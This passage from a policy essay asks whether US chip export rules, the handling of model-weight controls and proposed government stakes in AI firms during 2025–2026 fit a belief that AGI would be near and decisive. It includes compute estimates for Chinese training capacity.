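- total shipments of that chip to China and Macau would be no more than half of shipments to users in the United States;
- the buyer would screen its customers and keep out unauthorised remote users;
- an independent American laboratory had tested the chips.

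If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American users, for example, it could have sent up to 300,000 to China. The bureau said the conditions were meant to stop China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. That makes sense if the side with more computing power wins, but less so if AGI takes some fixed amount of computing, because every chip sold would then bring China closer to that amount, however many the Americans had.

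By 11 May 2026, officials had approved licences for 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested, according to a congressional report cited in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries accounted for 150,000 of the approved chips, although the Pentagon has linked Tencent to the Chinese military.

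An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. At 40 per cent of full speed, 150,000 of them would manage 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Luong's estimate for Grok 4, an American frontier model, is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the calculation is:

(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (6 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days

Tencent could therefore have trained a model on that scale in just over three months, if it had received all the chips and linked them together.

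On 14 July, however, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports of approved H200s to China had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in its third quarter, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports. A quarter of that is $600 million, a trivial price for anything decisive. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people as saying that Kessler had meanwhile been pressing his staff to approve the sales faster.

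### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the strictest US chip rule since Trump's return, which took effect on 19 November. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, though it still had licences to do so.

The rule mainly covers the renting of computing power. Since 2009 the bureau had held that a company providing computing power over the internet was not exporting anything, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not buy the best chips could therefore use them in a data centre in Malaysia, for example. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre abroad that they know will provide significant computing to companies based in any of the more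 than 20 countries, including China, under American arms embargoes (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer belongs to an American company.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The January rule covers chips rated below 21,000, so roughly 570 chips just under that rating would reach the threshold. With 16-bit operations, the threshold is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A developer staying below it would need more than four years at full speed to complete the 10²⁶ operations that made a model reportable under Biden's 2023 order. The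 threshold is low enough to keep a Chinese company from training a frontier model in one foreign data centre, or a linked group of them, without a licence.

The rule also exempted systems that recommend products and videos, because these "do not pose the same national security threat". Its stated aim was to stop companies in "countries of concern" from training advanced "SI" models, where "SI" means only AI. The exemption is the clearest sign in any of the chip rules that officials were trying to deny rivals frontier models in particular.

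But it is hard to read the rule as a settled change of view. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier, amid allegations about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented chips to Chinese firms. Officials were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. The scandal may explain the rule's timing, though lawyers had expected one like it for some time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it, an unusual thing for an agency to say about its own rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delay in restricting Megaspeed.

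On 20 November Bessent said that no more limits on selling older Nvidia chips to China were needed. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" to China. That was true of the most advanced chips, but the January rule remained in place, so at the end of November officials could still license H200s for sale inside China.

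### Can selling chips be a way of winning?

Someone who took AGI seriously might still sell chips to China to keep it dependent on American technology. If Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers lose customers and the money to improve their products. Washington can also threaten to cut off supplies later. Huang argued for years that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The argument could still be right even though his company stood to gain from it.

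There is some evidence that officials thought this way. On the day they dropped the diffusion rule, they warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American export law. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November restrictions, it still said it was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". The January rule, however, mentions only the security benefits of American leadership in AI and does not set out a theory of dependence.

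Renting out chips gives the seller much more power than selling them, because an American provider can end access overnight, while a sold chip keeps working after the seller falls out with the buyer. The China commission had recommended renting chips to Chinese customers for roughly this reason. By late 2026 the government had done nearly the reverse, placing new limits on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad and giving them a way to buy older ones at home. The policy makes more sense if the aim was to keep China a generation behind, since renting had given Chinese companies access to the newest chips.

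China's dependence on American chips would also take years to become useful to the United States. Building that dependence and depriving Chinese chipmakers of sales might well be the better plan if AGI were 15 years away, but if it were two years away, the computing power would matter immediately and the dependence hardly at all. The H200 sales are therefore hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI was both near and decisive, though they are compatible with believing only one of the two.

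### Weights: a control that never applied

The diffusion rule also contained the first American export control on model weights. It covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*). A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to much of the world. The control could also apply to weights produced abroad with American technology. The Commerce Department warned cloud companies in the United States to look out for foreign firms that used an American subsidiary to train a model and then took the weights home.

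This was the closest any administration had come to treating a model like a controlled weapon design. It would have done little directly to prevent theft, since anyone stealing weights would ignore the licence requirement, but it would have given developers a legal reason to know where their weights were.

The control lapsed in practice with the rest of the diffusion rule in May 2025, before any company had to comply. The November 2026 rule deleted it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. According to Gayed, who considered the control an attempt to police mathematics, officials also removed the definition of "model weights" from the export regulations.

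Officials abandoned the general rule on models in the same document that tightened control over chips. They could still restrict a particular model by directive, as they had done with Anthropic's in June.

No public federal rule requires a frontier developer to protect its model weights to a particular standard. The help offered in Trump's June memorandum and the security measures in the August framework are voluntary. Companies with security clearances must protect the classified information they handle, but that requirement doesn't cover their commercial models.

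This omission is the hardest of the government's to reconcile with a belief that AGI would be decisive. Lack of money does not explain it, because the companies would bear most of the cost of a security standard. Secrecy is also easier to keep than to restore, and Vannevar Bush had imposed it on uranium research before anyone knew whether a bomb would work. Officials in 2026 may have thought that companies had reason enough to guard their own products, or that strict security would slow them down. They may also have doubted that secrecy was worth much when Chinese developers could train their models on the answers of American ones, though that is also a reason to think no one can hold a lasting lead.

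### Shares in the companies

On 5 June 2026, the day he signed the memorandum, Trump said the government might take shares in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". By July, Sam Altman was reportedly suggesting that each of the leading companies give a 5 per cent stake to an American sovereign fund (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House. Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of the big AI companies.

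Trump was still undecided in the autumn. When *Time* asked whether the government could take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). No such deal had become public by early December.

These proposals were mainly about sharing wealth. A 5 per cent shareholder receives 5 per cent of the profits and has almost no say in what a company builds, whom it sells to or how it guards its weights. An official might support the proposals because he expected AI to make a few companies extraordinarily rich, perhaps at the expense of many workers, without believing that it would decide the balance of power. The government had also acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, so taking shares in a company did not require any view about AGI.

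Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns a company outright, from "soft" nationalisation, which includes small stakes and profit-sharing. Thierer opposes both. He argues that officials who own part of a company will end up deciding which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and he would prefer broad taxes or general regulation. His case is fairly convincing against the stakes Trump was considering. It would not persuade someone who thought AGI was a decisive weapon, because that person would not want the market to decide who had it.

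Officials said little about outright nationalisation. David Sacks warned against nationalising AI companies, but only after leaving his post. Hawley and Blumenthal had asked for a study of the option in a bill that did not pass. No senior member of the administration appears to have publicly argued for taking over a frontier developer or ruled it out. Some senators were wary even of smaller steps, such as the government taking stakes in companies. In June a Senate defence panel proposed an oversight board and compulsory briefings for the Pentagon's investments in private companies (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies*).

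Private ownership of AI developers is only modest evidence that the government saw little at stake in AGI, since the government can control a company without owning it. But a directive like the one Anthropic received in June can cut off users' access to a model without giving the government access before others, directing what the developer builds next, or keeping the developer running if its investors leave.
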